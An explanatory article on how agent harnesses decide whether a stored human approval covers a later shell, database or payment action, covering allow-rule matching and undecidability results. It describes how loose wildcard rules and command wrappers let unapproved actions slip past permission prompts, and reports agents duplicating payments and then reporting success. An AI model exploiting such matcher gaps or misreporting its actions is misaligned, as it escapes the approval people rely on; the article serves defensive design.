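# Deciding when two agent actions have the same consequence

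## Reusing an approval: what "the same consequence" can mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as shell commands, database statements and calls to web services. The programs that run agents usually ask a person before an action that could do damage, and many also remember the answer. They can then reuse an approval by letting a later action run without asking if it looks like one the person already approved. This is safe only if the later action does nothing the person did not agree to. To check that, the program would need to compare the consequences of the two actions, but it usually has only their text.

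### What a prompt shows and what it stores

A language model by itself only produces text. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) use the word "agent" for a system that combines such a model with non-AI components, which call and execute external tools. A tool might be a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a database client, or an API (an interface for sending requests between programs). The model writes a tool's name and arguments, the surrounding program runs the call and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. An approval prompt pauses this loop after the model has written a call and before the program runs it.

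Anthropic documents a typical approval prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a choice of answers. "Yes" allows only this call. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also stores an allow rule, which is an exact command or a pattern whose matches run without a prompt from then on. The asterisk stands for any further text, so the person approves many commands after reading only one.

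Products differ in how far a stored approval reaches. Claude Code saves its rule in a settings file at the root of the repository (the project folder under version control), and the rule applies in later sessions anywhere in that repository. Claude Code's permission to edit files, however, lapses when the session ends. Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also ties an approved shell command to the repository, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, but a permanently approved web domain applies in every session. The broadest option of this kind is Snowflake's "Always allow", described in *Permission modes*. Once a user selects it, the agent never prompts for that tool again on that machine, even if the tool is a shell.

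OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval policy that determines when it must ask for approval and a separate sandbox that limits what a command can do. A stored approval relaxes both. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves the approval in the user's home directory, and a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

These programs therefore store a command, the beginning of a command, a domain or the name of a tool, but no record of what the approved action did. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 production agents and objected to "always allow" because it silently widens what the agent may do. A product can also work without reusing approvals. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode in the early summer of 2026, it requested approval for every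 action that fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance.

### One approval and six later actions

Suppose an agent is working in a project whose `build` folder holds 40 files, all compiler output. The agent proposes `rm -rf build`. Here `rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and their contents, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. The person approves, and the command deletes the 40 files. This does no harm, because the next build recreates them. Later, with the same 40 files back in `build`, the agent proposes a different action.

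The table compares six such proposals with the approved command on two kinds of effect: the files an action deletes, and its exit code, the number a command returns to indicate success or failure to whatever runs next.

| Later action | What it deletes | Same effects as the approved command? | Any effect beyond the approved ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r -f ./build` | the same 40 files | yes, always | no |
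| `rm -rf build`, in another directory | whatever `build` holds there | no | yes |
| `find build -delete` | the same 40 files | yes, while `build` exists | no, while `build` exists |
| `rm -rf build dist` | the 40 files and everything in `dist` | no | yes |
| `rm -rf build/cache` | only the files in that subfolder | no | no |
| `npm run clean` | the same 40 files | yes, while the script stays as it is | no, while the script stays as it is |

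Comparing text fails in the second row because the commands are identical but delete different folders. `build` is a relative path, so the folder it refers to depends on the working directory (the folder in which the command runs). This can happen in practice because a rule that Claude Code stores for a repository also applies in its subdirectories. A repository with several packages may well have several `build` folders, and one of them could contain handwritten scripts.

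The last row fails in a similar way, except that the result depends on a file's contents instead of the working directory. npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and `npm run clean` runs whatever command is listed under the name "clean" in a project file called `package.json`. In the example, that command is `rm -rf build`. If the agent or anyone else edits the entry, `npm run clean` does something else, though its text stays the same. A smaller problem is that npm runs the script from the root of the package whatever the current directory is, so in a subfolder `npm run clean` and `rm -rf build` delete different things. Another is that, according to npm's *scripts* page, npm also runs any scripts with matching "pre" and "post" names, so in a project with a `postclean` entry it runs more than the approved command.

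### Equivalence in one state and in every state

The state is everything outside an action's text that its effects depend on, including the working directory, the contents of `package.json` and the rows of a database. Decision theory has long distinguished actions, states and outcomes in this way. Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* summarises Leonard Savage's framework, in which an act is a function from states of the world to consequences.

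Write $E(a, s)$ for the effects that action $a$ has in state $s$. Two actions $a$ and $b$ are equivalent in one state $s$ if

$$E(a, s) = E(b, s),$$

and they are equivalent in every state if this equation holds whatever $s$ is. In Savage's terms, the weaker relation means that two functions agree at a point, and the stronger one means that they are the same function.

`rm -r -f ./build` meets the stronger condition. Writing the two options separately makes no difference to `rm`, and `./build` names the same folder as `build` wherever the command runs. `find build -delete` meets only the weaker one. `find` searches folders, and with `-delete` it removes everything it finds, including `build` itself. If the folder exists and nothing blocks the deletion, the two commands leave the disk in the same state and both report success. If the folder is missing, `rm` still reports success, because the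 manual page *rm(1p)* specifies that under `-f` a missing file produces no message and does not change the exit code. `find` prints an error and reports failure. If the agent has chained a further step to run only on success, that step therefore runs after `rm` but not after `find`.

Whether two actions must be equivalent only in the current state or in later states too depends on when the program compares them. If it compares them just before the second one runs, equivalence in the current state is enough, provided the program can determine that state and nothing changes before the action runs. A stored rule will also apply in states that did not exist when the person gave the approval. Either the actions must be equivalent in all of those states, or the program must check the state again each time.

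### Reuse needs containment

An agent with approval to run `rm -rf build` doesn't need to ask again before running `rm -rf build/cache`. The commands are not equivalent, but the person has already agreed to lose all 40 files, and the second command deletes only some of them. Reusing an approval therefore requires only containment, meaning that every effect of the new action is among the effects already approved. Approval to delete the subfolder would not cover `rm -rf build`, because that command also deletes other files.

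People who compare actions by hand seem to have no trouble distinguishing a safer action from an equivalent one. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged whether 200 sampled tool calls carried out the intended action. Six of the calls did something narrower or safer than the original proposal, and both reviewers marked all six as safer but not equivalent. A matcher, the procedure that decides whether an earlier approval covers a new action, would have sent all six back to the user if it required equivalence.

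The person approved $a$ in a state $s$, and the new action $b$ will run in a later state $t$. Containment requires all of $E(b, t)$ to lie among the approved effects, which could mean either $E(a, s)$, the 40 particular deletions of that day, or $E(a, t)$, whatever `rm -rf build` would delete now. If it means $E(a, s)$, the approval may not cover running the same command again, because after a rebuild that produces 43 files, three of the deletions are new. The wider reading, $E(a, t)$, always covers the repeated command, even if it would now delete handwritten notes that a colleague has left in `build`.

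"Don't ask again" only makes sense on something like the wide reading, but what the person saw should also matter. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which agents reach their tools, a program lists the files an agent is about to delete and waits for confirmation. Someone who has read that list can fairly claim to have agreed to delete only those files, whereas someone who saw only `rm -rf build` agreed to delete a folder and may not have considered its contents.

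Reusing an approval can also be wrong when containment holds. Suppose a person approves `cp -r notes backup && rm -rf notes`, which copies a folder and, if the copy succeeds, deletes the original. A later `rm -rf notes` on its own passes the test because it has no effect that the approved command lacked, but it may destroy the only copy. The person accepted the deletion because of the backup, and approving effects together does not mean approving each one alone. A test that looks only for additional effects cannot detect that the backup is missing.

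Claude Code comes close to this problem. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. Approving `git status && npm test` this way saves a rule for `npm test`, which is harmless because the tests do not depend on the status report. The same procedure would save a separate rule for the deletion in the backup example.

One repair is to reuse the approved bundle only as a whole, which means more approval prompts. The other is to count a different effect, such as whether the folder's contents still exist anywhere. By that measure, the approved command lost nothing, while the bare deletion loses the whole folder. The deletion's effects are then not contained in those of the approved command, so the containment check correctly fails.

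### Doing the same thing twice

For payments, the choice between the narrow and the wide reading can cost money. Suppose a person approves a transfer of 200 dollars to a supplier, and the agent later issues exactly the same call. If the approved effects are treated as a plain set, "200 dollars to the supplier" is already in it, so the second transfer counts as approved even though it sends another 200 dollars. The system therefore needs to count effects as well as list them, so that the first transfer uses up an approval for one payment.

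Some actions avoid this problem because they are idempotent, meaning that doing them several times has the same result as doing them once. In a draft standard for web services, Jena applies the term to web requests according to their intended effect on the server. A request to delete a record is idempotent, but a POST request, which programs commonly use to create something, is not. `rm -rf build` is idempotent in this sense because a second run straight after the first has nothing to delete. After a rebuild, however, it would delete 40 files again, so its consequence still depends on the current state.

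A careful agent can still repeat a payment. Suppose it sends a request and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, or the request may still be on its way. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the retry is the payment the person approved in the first case and an additional payment in the other two. Comparing the two calls cannot show which case it is, and checking the account may not either, because a payment still in transit does not appear there.

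Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions, using nine recent models, six simulated services and 25,930 episodes. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models checked whether the action had gone through before retrying it. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still in transit and the check found nothing. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. That seems right for approvals too, since the person agreed to one charge and a refund is a further action. The agents' own reports are little help in detecting duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

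The remedy that worked best in Li's tests is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the service executes each label at most once. When every write accepted such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Keys help with reusing an approval because the text of the two calls can be compared without knowing the service's hidden state. If the retry carries the same key as the approved call, it can't cause a second payment, whether or not the first attempt went through. If the key is new, the call is a new payment and the person should be told about it.

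### Which effects count

Whether two actions have the same consequence depends on which changes someone has chosen to count as effects. If only files count, `find build -delete` is equivalent to `rm -rf build` even when the folder is missing, because both then delete nothing. If the exit code also counts, they differ in that case. If the `clean` script also sends a usage report to a server, `npm run clean` has the same effect on files as the approved command but an additional effect on the network. Timing can matter too, though it usually seems too minor to count. A database statement that should take a second might leave exactly the right rows behind but lock a table for an hour.

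If every effect counts as part of an action's consequence, hardly any two actions are equivalent in every state. When `rm` fails to delete a file, for example, its error message typically repeats the path as the user typed it, so even `rm -rf build` and `rm -r -f ./build` can print different messages in states where a deletion fails.

In one case from Pochampally's benchmark, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can move a file to the Trash, from which the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. A matcher that only checks whether the file has left the folder will treat these actions as the same, so approval to move the file to the Trash will also cover deleting it permanently. A matcher that considers whether the file can be recovered will distinguish them. However, it may also reject moving a file to the Trash when the user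 approved permanent deletion, because the Trash keeps a copy. Most people would accept that substitution, but someone deleting a file for privacy would not.

The Model Context Protocol has a small shared vocabulary for such choices. A server can attach four hints to a tool it offers: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. A tool without hints counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. The hints describe the tool as a whole, not a given call, and the maintainers warn that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. They also point out that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are in the session. Searching a mailbox doesn't change it, but if the session also contains a tool for sending data out, the search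 may be the first step in a leak. A matcher that checks only for changes to files and records will treat every such search as harmless.

### Two errors and five views

A matcher can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it applies an approval to an action the approval does not cover, and the action runs unapproved. For example, a rule that checks only how a command begins would allow `rm -rf build dist` because `rm -rf build` was approved. In a false mismatch, it fails to apply an approval to an action the approval does cover, and the person gets a needless question, perhaps about `rm -r -f ./build`.

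The second error can be very frequent. In one part of Pochampally's study, models that had asked for permission received a fixed "yes" and then acted. A strict rule that required every argument to match the expected one accepted 56 of 122 calls. The two reviewers checked 40 of the calls made after a "yes" and judged all 40 to be the intended action. In the larger set of calls, the strict rule accepted 600 of 1,011, while the reviewers put the share that were the intended action at about 94% and 96%. Most of the rejected calls differed in formatting. The tools were simulated and the reviewers came from Pochampally's own lab, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real shell.

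Needless questions also reduce safety. Michael and Roesner note that people who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should. Repeated false mismatches can therefore lead an impatient user to click "always allow", which then produces false matches.

A matcher is sound if it never makes a false match, and complete if it never makes a false mismatch. No program can be both for every pair of actions, so proposals differ on what to do instead. The most literal one has an approval cover the command text the user saw and as little else as possible. Another rewrites every action into a canonical form, one standard way of writing it, before comparing them, so that `rm -r -f ./build` and `rm -rf build` match. A more ambitious proposal allows an action only after a program has proved that its effects are the same as those of the approved one. Where a proof isn't feasible, the new action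 can first run on a copy of the files or the database, and the matcher can compare the resulting changes with the approved ones. Some would stop matching actions and instead limit what an agent can access and make its mistakes reversible.

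## Why no program can decide it in every case

No matcher can be both sound and complete, because anyone who had one could use it to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s. If such a matcher did exist, we wouldn't need to choose among these views.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program $P$ and any input $x$, whether $P$ eventually stops when it runs on $x$. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a week, it may be about to stop, or it may never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether that program would stop, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem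 showed that it never does.

Turing's proof starts by supposing that a program called `halts` can always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, `contrary`, which takes the text of any program and uses `halts` to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the result is yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. The result is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

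A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. The proof holds however `halts` works. A language model running on a computer is also a program, so the result still holds when a more capable model compares the two commands.

### Two ways to delete a file

Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker. To find out whether $P$ stops on $x$, they could write two actions:

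- $A$ runs $P$ on $x$, discards the output, and then deletes `notes.txt`.
- $B$ deletes `notes.txt` immediately.

If $P$ stops on $x$, then $A$ deletes the file and has the same effect as $B$. If $P$ runs forever, $A$ never deletes the file. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore answer "the same" exactly when $P$ stops, which would solve the halting problem for every $P$ and $x$. That is impossible, so no such checker exists.

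The argument works only if $P$ has no effects of its own, which $A$ can ensure by running $P$ in an interpreter with no access to the disk or the network. Running time must also not count as an effect, since otherwise the delay alone would distinguish $A$ from $B$. $A$ can be written without understanding $P$, by pasting in $P$'s text. An agent's shell can run actions like this because it has loops and variables and can start programs in any other language.

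The argument assumes nothing about the state except that `notes.txt` exists. So no checker can always decide equivalence correctly, even in a single state and even if it has complete information about every file on the disk, which it usually doesn't.

If every action is certain to finish, a program can decide equivalence in one state by running both actions on copies of that state and comparing the results. But equivalence in every state is still undecidable. Let $C$ read a number $n$ from a file, run $P$ on $x$ for at most $n$ steps, and delete `notes.txt` only if $P$ has stopped by then. $C$ always finishes. It is equivalent in every state to an action that does nothing if and only if $P$ never stops on $x$, because if $P$ does stop, some large enough $n$ leads to the deletion. Testing $C$ with $n = 1{,}000$ or $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ can't rule out a deletion at a larger value. Stored allow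 rules raise this harder version of the problem because they also apply in later states.

### Containment is undecidable too

Reusing an approval requires only containment, but no program can decide this weaker requirement in every case either. Suppose the person approved a command that displays `notes.txt` and changes nothing, and the agent now proposes $A$. The approval covers $A$ only if $A$ never deletes the file, and so only if $P$ never stops on $x$. A perfect containment checker would therefore also solve the halting problem.

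If the person had approved $B$ instead, the approval would cover $A$ whether or not $P$ stops, because $A$ deletes either the one file they agreed to lose or nothing. So containment is sometimes easy to establish for two actions whose equivalence is hard to establish. But containment can't be easier to decide in general. Two actions are equivalent exactly when each one's effects contain the other's, so a program that could always decide containment could also decide equivalence by checking both directions.

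Containment is also harder to confirm than to rule out. If $P$ stops, a program can detect this by running it, so it can eventually detect every violation of this kind. The action is safe if $P$ runs forever, but waiting never confirms that. Turing's argument shows that no procedure can confirm every program that runs forever, even with unlimited time for each one. A sound containment checker will therefore always miss some actions that an approval covers.

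### Rice's theorem

Deleting a file is only one example. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that the same difficulty affects every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

Rice identified each program with the set of numbers it produces. A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members, perhaps without ever finishing. Number all programs, write $W_n$ for the set that program $n$ lists, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be any class of recursively enumerable sets. The theorem states that

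$$\{\,n : W_n \in \mathcal{C}\,\}$$

is decidable only if $\mathcal{C}$ is empty or contains every recursively enumerable set. If some programs list a set in $\mathcal{C}$ and others do not, no algorithm can always tell which is which.

East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* gives a version closer to the problem of matching actions. Two programs are equivalent if they stop on the same inputs and return the same output for each of those inputs. A collection of programs respects equivalence if, whenever it contains a program, it also contains every equivalent program. Every such collection is undecidable, except the empty one and the one that contains all programs.

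The proof generalises the construction with the deleted file. If a program that runs forever lacks some property of behaviour, and some program $Q$ has it, we can write a program that runs $P$ on $x$ and then behaves like $Q$. This new program has the property exactly when $P$ stops on $x$, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. If a program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for its negation.

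The set of all programs equivalent to a single approved command is undecidable, because it respects equivalence, contains the command itself and leaves out many other programs. A perfect matcher is therefore impossible even for one approval that someone has studied in advance. Replacing the approved command with a written policy doesn't help, since "deletes nothing outside `build`" is also a property of what a program does.

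### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to decide, such as whether a command starts with `rm -rf build`. Allow rules are decidable because they check text like this, but they can't track consequences exactly because equivalent commands can have different text.

A program can also decide questions about bounded runs. It can find out whether an action finishes within a million steps in a given state by running it for a million steps on a copy of that state. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College separate questions about what a machine computes from structural ones, such as whether it ever uses more than 500 cells of memory on a given input. A program can decide the memory question because 500 cells can hold only finitely many different contents, so a machine that stays within them must either stop or return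 to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever.

The same reasoning makes the halting problem decidable for real computers, since they all have finite memory. This is of little use, because a machine with just a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

A time limit is more practical. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) trained one model to write a variant of a program that behaves differently on some input, and another to find such an input. They checked each answer by running both programs under a time limit, which they randomised so that the first model couldn't exploit a fixed one. This kind of test is much better at rejecting a match than at confirming one, because a single input can prove that two programs differ but is very weak evidence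 that they are equivalent.

The theorem also allows what Rice called "special methods for particular functions". Wiles's proof settled the behaviour of one program that nobody could previously predict, and a much simpler argument shows that `rm -r -f ./build` is equivalent to `rm -rf build`. Undecidability means that no single method works for every pair. It doesn't determine how often a good method would fail on the commands agents actually propose, many of which are short and have no loops. But hard cases must exist, and an attacker who can influence an agent's commands has a reason to look for them.

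### Choosing which error to make

A checker that always answers either "the same" or "different" can't be both sound and complete, because it would then decide equivalence in every case. Its designer has to accept some false matches or some false mismatches, or let it answer "unknown".

Soundness and completeness are each easy to guarantee alone. A matcher that always answers "different" is sound, and ChatGPT's chat mode behaved this way by asking every time. A matcher that always answers "the same" is complete, as Snowflake's "Always allow" is for a whole tool. It is hard to guarantee one while rarely violating the other.

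*Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sound verifiers from complete ones for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If a sound verifier proves two queries equivalent, they return the same results on every possible database, but they may still be equivalent if it finds no proof. A complete verifier instead looks for a counterexample, meaning a small database on which the results differ.

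One example uses a table of hotels. The first query lists the hotels with fewer than four stars, followed by the hotels that cost less than 500. The second query lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. A complete verifier uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, to search for a table on which the results differ. A table with one row is enough. If it holds only a five-star hotel that costs 400, the first query returns that hotel and the second returns nothing.

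The verifier can't check tables of every size, so it limits the number of rows it considers. If the limit is three rows and it finds no counterexample, the two queries agree on all tables with up to three rows but may disagree on larger ones. For example, one query might delete cancelled orders, while another does the same but deletes every order once the table exceeds 1,000 rows. A search limited to three rows would find no difference between them, so the verifier would wrongly report a match.

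A program can therefore reuse an approval only when a sound checker finds that the new action has the same consequence as the approved one or falls within what was approved. After any other answer, the program should ask the person. The checker may search for a proof indefinitely, so it needs a time limit, and running out of time should count as "unknown". If the checker finds a counterexample, the program should still ask, but the prompt can show the person a case in which the new action does something different.

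The problem is easier than it may seem from the theorems, because a program can decline to treat two actions as equivalent whenever it has no proof. A compiler can keep the original code instead of replacing it with a faster version, and a matcher can show a prompt instead of skipping it. Since incompleteness in the matcher only leads to extra questions, the usefulness of a sound checker depends on how many of the harmless actions it can recognise.

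### What a program can decide, and the cost

A checker can be both sound and complete if the language of the actions is restricted enough. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench*, a benchmark of program pairs, that existing techniques for checking equivalence focus on specific domains.

Finite automata are among the cases that need the least computation. A finite automaton is a machine that reads text one character at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. To compare two deterministic automata, a program feeds both the same characters and tracks the pair of internal states they reach. If the automata have $m$ and $n$ internal states, there are at most $mn$ pairs to examine. The automata accept the same texts exactly when no reachable pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one. Simple patterns such as `npm test *` translate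 into automata, so a program can decide whether one allow rule covers every command that another covers. For complicated patterns, the translation can increase the number of internal states exponentially. The method also compares only the texts of the commands, not what the commands do.

Equivalence is also decidable for loop-free programs that work on fixed-size data. Each value is a fixed number of bits, so each instruction can be written as a logical formula relating the bits before it runs to the bits after. The checker combines the formulas for both programs, using the same input bits for each, and adds the condition that their outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the combined formula. Any such input is a counterexample, and if there is none, the programs are equivalent.

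Suppose one cleanup script deletes a file if it is old and large, or old and unused. Another deletes it if it is old and either large or unused. Three yes-or-no facts give eight cases, and the scripts agree in all of them. A checker can handle a loop with a known limit by writing out each repetition. One pair of programs in *EquiBench* counts the 1s in a number held in a processor register. One program uses a loop and the other uses a single hardware instruction, and an automatic optimiser has verified that they are equivalent.

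Each additional input bit doubles the number of cases, so two 64-bit inputs give $2^{128}$. Finding an input that satisfies such a formula is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and a fast method would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Good solvers usually avoid trying every case, but the formulas can get large. Ding and colleagues report that an earlier encoding turned a pair of queries with 29 syntactic elements into a formula with 2,916 elements for tables of one row and 18,001 for tables of up to three rows.

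File operations can also be compared under similar restrictions. A program without loops that names every path it touches depends on only a finite part of the disk, chiefly on whether each path exists and whether it is a file or a folder. *Rehearsal* (2015) presents a verification tool for Puppet, a language in which administrators describe how a computer should be configured. The tool answers two questions about equivalence: whether every permitted order of a description's steps gives the same result (determinism), and whether applying the description twice gives the same result as applying it once (idempotence). It accepts only descriptions without `exec`, the construct that runs an arbitrary command, because allowing arbitrary programs would bring back the halting problem. A checker for agent actions under the same restriction could handle `rm -r -f ./build`, but for `npm run clean` it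 would have to read the script behind the command or ask the person.

For databases, the classic decidable case is the conjunctive query, which selects rows by conditions joined only with "and". Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 how to decide containment for these queries. Write $R(x, y)$ for "$x$ reports to $y$" and consider

$$Q_1(x) : R(x, y) \qquad\qquad Q_2(x) : R(x, y) \text{ and } R(y, z).$$

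$Q_1$ selects everyone who has a manager, and $Q_2$ selects everyone whose manager also has a manager. By Chandra and Merlin's theorem, every result of $Q_2$ is a result of $Q_1$ exactly when the variables of $Q_1$ can be mapped to those of $Q_2$ so that the selected variable stays the selected variable and every condition of $Q_1$ becomes a condition of $Q_2$. Mapping $x$ to $x$ and $y$ to $y$ works, so approval to delete the accounts that $Q_1$ selects also covers those that $Q_2$ selects. No such mapping exists from $Q_2$ to $Q_1$, because $Q_1$ has no condition that $R(y, z)$ could become, so $Q_1$ can select people whom $Q_2$ does not. In a company where Ana reports to Ben and nobody else reports to anyone, $Q_1$ selects Ana and $Q_2$ selects no one.

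The theorem treats results as sets, so it ignores duplicates. This suits deletion, because a row can only be deleted once, but not an agent that makes one payment for every row returned. The problem is NP-complete, but its difficulty grows with the length of the queries, not the size of the database. Two queries with five variables each have at most $5^5 = 3{,}125$ mappings to try, which takes a computer almost no time.

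In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard form of satisfiability needs time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), both in Computational Complexity, that P versus NP is still open and that he expects no practical gain over existing solvers. These decidable cases therefore remain as hard in practice as before. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

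Conjunctive queries can't express "not". Full relational algebra, the set of operations on which SQL is based, adds a difference operation that keeps the rows of one table that do not appear in another. Adding this operation makes equivalence undecidable because of a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence of first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", is true in some finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them.

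A database is a finite structure of this kind. For any first-order sentence, a program can write a query that returns a row if the sentence is true of the database and nothing if it is false. The sentence is true in no finite structure if and only if this query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing. A perfect equivalence checker for relational algebra would therefore decide the problem that Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable.

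The difficulty comes from the infinite number of possible databases, like the infinite number of values of $n$ for the action $C$, and not from infinite loops, since every one of these queries finishes on every database. A program that checks larger and larger databases will eventually find any difference between two queries, but it will search forever if they are equivalent. Every sound method for proving equivalence also fails on some equivalent pairs.

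## First view: an approval covers the command text the user saw

On this view, a person who approves `rm -rf build` has approved that text. A later command may run without a prompt if it has the same text or matches a pattern the person agreed to store. Any other command triggers a new prompt.

One argument for this view is that someone who approves `rm -rf build` may never have heard of `find`, and nobody asked them about `find build -delete`. A program that skips the second prompt because the two commands do the same thing relies on a claim about consequences that the person never saw and probably can't check. Comparing text requires no such claim, takes almost no time and always finishes. The stored rule is a short line in a settings file that its owner can read, edit or delete.

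The result is also predictable, so people can test a rule before they rely on it. In Codex, people can list commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule.

The drawback is that even a trivial difference in the text triggers another prompt. Salesforce accepts this in its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, where a user who lists `git status` as a safe command still gets a prompt for `git status --short`. The documentation recommends starting with exact-match rules like this one and adding patterns only for commands the user has come to trust.

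### Sudo's command lists

Administrators have used rules of this kind for decades in `sudo`, a Unix program that lets a user run permitted commands with someone else's privileges, usually the administrator's. The `sudoers` file lists who may run what. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a rule that names only a program permits it with any arguments, a rule that also gives arguments permits only those, and a rule with empty quotation marks after the program's name permits it only without arguments.

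Wildcards in `sudo` rules can permit more than the administrator intended. The manual's example is the rule `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*`, which is meant to let operators read old log files such as `messages.1`. But `sudo` compares all the arguments as a single string, and the asterisk matches spaces too, so the rule also permits a command that names a second file, even the system's file of password hashes. Sudo (2022) demonstrated the same problem with a similar rule and recommended regular expressions, a more precise pattern language added in version 1.9.10. With a regular expression, the administrator can specify which characters may follow `messages` and exclude the space.

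`sudo` can also check some of the state that plain text matching ignores. A rule can fix the working directory, and by default the command gets a fresh, minimal set of environment variables. A rule can also include a digest, a fingerprint computed from the program file's contents. In one example, a rule lets operators run a backup script in a folder they can write to. If anyone edits the script, its digest changes and the rule no longer matches. But a digest of npm wouldn't detect a change to the script that `npm run clean` runs, because that script is in `package.json`.

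Rules in `sudoers` can also have an end date, but the rules Claude Code saves for shell commands stay in force until someone removes them.

### How Claude Code matches a command

Claude Code's documentation describes a matcher that does more than compare two strings. A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, and everything before it must appear as written. The pattern `ls *` matches `ls` alone or with any arguments, but not the separate program `lsof`, because the space is part of the rule. `ls*` matches both programs. An asterisk in the middle can match more than the rule's author expects. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that `git * main` matches both `git log --oneline main`, which displays history, and `git push origin main`, which publishes it.

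Suppose the rule `npm test *` is in force and the agent proposes `cd packages/api && timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code splits this line at the `&&`, as it would at a semicolon, a pipe or a line break. Each part must qualify by itself, so a rule for one command can't let a second one through. The first part, `cd packages/api`, only moves to another folder inside the project, which Claude Code counts as read-only. The second part begins with `timeout 30`, which stops a command that runs for more than 30 seconds. Claude Code removes this wrapper and compares the remaining `npm test` with the rule. Both parts qualify, so the line runs without a prompt.

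Claude Code removes only a short, fixed list of wrappers, such as `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, which run the command that follows them and do little else. It doesn't remove `npx`, `docker exec` or `devbox run`, which run a command in another environment. A rule such as `devbox run *` therefore approves any command after `run`, including one that deletes the current folder. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command instead.

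Environment variables get similar treatment. `NODE_ENV=test npm test` matches `npm test *` because Anthropic lists `NODE_ENV` as safe to ignore. If a command sets any variable not on that list, no allow rule matches it, since a variable can change what a program does.

Some commands need no rule. Claude Code has a built-in set that it treats as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the forms of `git` that only display information. Here the matcher relies on knowledge of effects, which Anthropic's programmers worked out in advance for each program. The exceptions show how much of this knowledge they needed:

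- `find` loses its read-only status when it has an option that deletes files, writes files or runs other commands. Even the rule `find *` doesn't cover those forms, though an exact rule can.
- `find`, `sort` and `git` prompt if they contain an unquoted asterisk. The shell replaces the asterisk with file names before the command runs, and one of those names could have the form of an option such as `-delete`.
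- A `cd` into a different folder followed by `git` prompts, because `git` can run scripts stored in the new folder.
- A command that sends its output to a file needs permission for that file too. A rule for `git commit *` covers the commit but not the file.

When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

According to the documentation, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. For some commands, the user can approve only the current call and has to write any standing rule by hand. This nearly puts the first view into practice, except that the prompt may show a pattern rather than an exact command.

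### Why deny rules match more than allow rules

Claude Code also has deny rules, which block a command, and ask rules, which force a prompt. It interprets allow rules narrowly, because they do harm when they match too many commands, and deny rules broadly, because they do harm when they match too few.

A compound command runs without a prompt only if every part could run without one, but a single forbidden part blocks the whole command, even if that part is inside a loop or nested in another command. Setting an unfamiliar variable at the start of a command stops an allow rule from matching but not a deny rule, so a rule against `rm *` still blocks `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`. Similarly, when a file rule is checked against a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

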